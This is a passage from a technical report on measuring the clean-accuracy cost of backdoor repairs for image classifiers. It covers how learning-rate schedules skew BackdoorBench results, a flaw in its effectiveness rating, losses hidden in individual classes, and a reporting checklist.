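Most models in this position are clean, so the accuracy a repair loses on clean models makes up most of its expected loss. It can also change which repair is better. On a model known to be backdoored, SAU loses less accuracy than NAD, 1.39 points against 2.10. If the chance of a backdoor is only 5%, the expected loss is about 2.6 points for SAU and about 0.4 for NAD. SAU has the smaller expected loss only when that chance is above about 77%.

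Xu and colleagues found four pairs of defences that changed order in this way on BadNets models, but only after their planned test of the rankings had failed. None of the reversals had statistical support on WaNet or Blended models. The formula is sound, but defenders need figures for the attacks and networks relevant to them.

The formula also doesn't account for whether the repair works. Fine-tuning removed the backdoor in all 11 *BadNets* runs but in none of the eight Blended runs, where the trigger still worked 87.5% of the time on average. A defender who chose fine-tuning for its small expected loss of accuracy would have had almost no protection against Blended. It makes sense to compare only repairs that remove the backdoors the defender is worried about.

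### How one learning-rate setting reversed the sign

Some papers report that repairing a backdoored model makes it more accurate. Xu and colleagues traced many of these gains to the learning-rate schedule in the benchmark BackdoorBench. The learning rate controls the size of each weight update, and training normally lowers it towards the end so that the network can settle. For the WaNet, input-aware and BPP attacks, BackdoorBench scheduled the first reduction for epoch 100 of a 100-epoch run, so it never took effect. The original code for these attacks used the same schedule in runs of 600 to 1,000 epochs.

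To test the effect, they swapped the schedules of WaNet and BadNets and left everything else unchanged. The table gives the twins' accuracy before repair and the tare (accuracy lost) of three repairs, in percentage points. A negative tare is a gain.

| Attack recipe | Learning rate | Twin before repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Constant (original setting) | 91.50% | −1.99 | −1.68 | −1.85 |
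| WaNet | Declining | 94.18% | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| *BadNets* | Declining (original setting) | 93.71% | 0.13 | 1.05 | 0.33 |
| *BadNets* | Constant | 91.09% | −2.29 | −1.95 | −2.00 |

The learning-rate schedule predicted whether accuracy rose or fell in 131 of the 132 combinations of run and repair. None of these twins had a working backdoor, so removing one cannot explain the gains in accuracy.

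Adding each change to the starting accuracy gives between 93.4% and 93.7% for all four groups of twins after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning brought the networks to roughly the same level, so the undertrained ones gained accuracy and the fully trained ones lost it. NAD had much the same effect, but I-BAU did not bring the networks to a common level.

A defender who receives an undertrained model benefits from fine-tuning it, but that doesn't mean the same repair would preserve the accuracy of a well-trained model. Xu and colleagues read 48 papers proposing backdoor defences and found two whose claims of no accuracy loss depended on undertrained models. One of them, the TSBD paper, reported that average CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 91.34% to 91.70%. When Xu and colleagues ran the TSBD code on never-poisoned WaNet twins, accuracy rose by 1.11 points for twins trained with the constant learning rate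 but fell by 2.59 points for those trained with the declining one.

The effect also appeared in BackdoorBox, a separate software package. There, shortening the WaNet run so that the learning rate never fell lowered the twin's accuracy by 8.6 points, and fine-tuning then recovered 6.1 of them. The schedule changed the twin's accuracy more than twice as much on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10. The experiments did not include larger images. At 1% poisoning, most of the attacks failed to plant a backdoor, so the runs at that rate could not test the effect.

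### The flaw in the defence effectiveness rating

BackdoorBench's defence effectiveness rating hides gains like these. Its full formula is

[max(0, fall in attack success) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

The second "max" counts any rise in accuracy as no change. If a repair lowers attack success by 95 points and raises accuracy by 2, the rating is 0.975, the same as if accuracy had not changed. The rating alone does not show that the starting model might have been undertrained. Xu and colleagues used the benchmark's public CIFAR-10 results to calculate ratings for five repairs. The rule hid an accuracy gain in 13 of 15 results for the undertrained models and in none of 25 for fully trained ones.

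Allowing negative costs would show the gains in accuracy but would not fix the rating. In the example, the score would rise to 0.985, so a repair would score higher for starting from a worse model. It is better to report attack success, the signed change in accuracy and the tare separately. Repairs of the same backdoored model all start from the same accuracy, so the problem mainly affects comparisons between attacks and claims that a repair loses no accuracy.

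### Estimating the cost without an exact twin

Someone who downloads a model usually can't train an exact clean twin of it, because they don't know which training images were poisoned. Xu and colleagues suggest using an independently trained clean model with the same design and training recipe. For fine-tuning, NAD, fine-pruning and SAU, the substitute's accuracy after repair differed from the true twin's by 0.12 to 0.68 points on average. That is close enough to detect a 2-point loss, but not the 0.13-point loss from fine-tuning. For Neural Cleanse, I-BAU, ANP and ABL, the average error was between 1.6 and 6.8 points, because their results varied much more from run to run.

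A defender can check an estimate of the accuracy lost to a repair by repairing two or three clean models. If their accuracies after the repair differ by more than the estimated loss, the defender needs to use more models. The clean models must also be trained the same way as the model they stand in for, since a different learning-rate schedule alone can reverse the result.

The drop in accuracy also depends on how much clean data the repair uses. In one experiment, fine-pruning lowered the accuracy of never-poisoned models by 3.79 points when it used 1% of the training data and by 0.28 points when it used all of it. Accuracy losses reported in different papers are therefore not directly comparable if the repairs used different amounts of clean data.

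### What average accuracy hides

A small average loss can conceal a large loss in one class. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, define the loss for a class c as

loss_c = max(0, accuracy on c before repair − accuracy on c after repair)

On a test set with 100 equally common classes, a 30-point loss in one class lowers average accuracy by only 0.3 points. If another class gains 30 points, the average doesn't change. Song and colleagues therefore report the loss in the worst-affected class and the average loss over the worst-affected fifth of classes.

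The researchers applied six repairs to backdoored models in three repetitions, using 5% of the training data. In each repetition, they considered only versions of the repaired model with attack success of at most 10%, and kept the one with the highest average accuracy. The accuracy losses in individual classes therefore come from models that a tester using the standard measures would have chosen. The table shows the *BadNets* results on CIFAR-100, in percentage points. D3 is a repair that moves the weights away from their backdoored values.

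| Repair | Change in average accuracy | Loss in worst fifth of classes | Loss in worst class | Loss in attacker's target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −0.58 | 7.05 | 13.67 | 2.00 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.55 | 6.53 | 16.00 | 3.33 |
| ANP | −1.91 | 12.43 | 52.00 | 52.00 |
| I-BAU | −4.60 | 17.25 | 29.00 | 8.00 |
| D3 | −7.72 | 18.22 | 29.67 | 2.33 |
| NAD | −8.98 | 21.98 | 30.33 | 4.00 |

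ANP had the fourth-largest loss in the worst fifth of classes, but it made the model misclassify more than half of the test images in the attacker's target class. A defender who checked only average accuracy would have seen a loss of less than 2 points. Average accuracy can rise while one class gets much worse. On a CIFAR-100 model with an input-aware backdoor, D3 raised average accuracy by 0.72 points, but the worst class lost between 24 and 26 points in each repetition.

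Defenders need to check more than the target class, which was never the worst affected in 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair. On the GTSRB traffic signs, none of the repairs of the WaNet model harmed the target class, but other classes lost up to 16.4 points. Different repairs also tended to harm different classes. When Song and colleagues compared the most affected classes for each pair of repairs, the typical overlap was 22% of the classes on either list. A defender who switches to another repair therefore needs to identify the vulnerable classes again.

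Some of these losses could be due to chance. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so one image changes a class's accuracy by a full point. Suppose a repair breaks about ten correct predictions and corrects about ten wrong ones in every class, on average. Random variation would then produce a loss of about 11 points in the worst of the 100 classes. The 13.67-point loss for fine-tuning is not far above that, but the 52-point loss for ANP is far too large to explain this way. Repairing an otherwise identical model that was never poisoned and measuring its class losses would help show which losses are related to the backdoor, and repeating the repair would show how much the results vary.

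Accuracy within a class can also hide changes to individual predictions. In the invented example from the start of this report, a repair reduced the number of correct labels from 940 to 925 out of 1,000. This could happen in very different ways:

| | Correct before, wrong after | Wrong before, correct after | Correct before and after | Share of correct predictions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair A | 15 | 0 | 925 | 98.4% |
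| Repair B | 60 | 45 | 880 | 93.6% |

Both repairs lower accuracy by 1.5 points, but repair B introduces four times as many new errors. This matters if people or other software already rely on the model's correct answers. For example, a factory may have designed its inspection process around the products that a classifier handles reliably, so new errors on those products could cause trouble even if the classifier improves on others. Song and colleagues measured accuracy by class rather than by image, so their results do not show how many individual correct predictions the repairs preserved. A defender can count them by running the model on the same test images before and after the repair.

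The same count helps the tester judge whether a small loss is real. With repair A, all 15 changes are for the worse, which is very unlikely to be chance. With repair B, 105 predictions changed for a net loss of 15, but if gains and losses were equally likely, a net change of up to about 20 in either direction would be unsurprising. The tester would need more images to tell whether repair B lowers accuracy.

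### A reporting checklist

A report on a defence's accuracy cost should include:

- clean accuracy before and after the defence, on images that the defence did not use, with any gain shown as a gain;
- the reference model's design, training data, number of epochs and learning-rate schedule;
- for adversarial training, the norm and budget, the accuracy of the same network trained without attacks, and the accuracy of the best ordinary model the defender could deploy;
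- for a backdoor repair, the cost on both a backdoored model and a never-poisoned one, and the amount and source of the clean data;
- for a repair that depends on a detector, the share of clean models that it flags;
- the number of training runs and the spread of their results;
- the loss in the worst class and the worst fifth of classes, with the number of test images per class;
- the share of previously correct predictions that stay correct.
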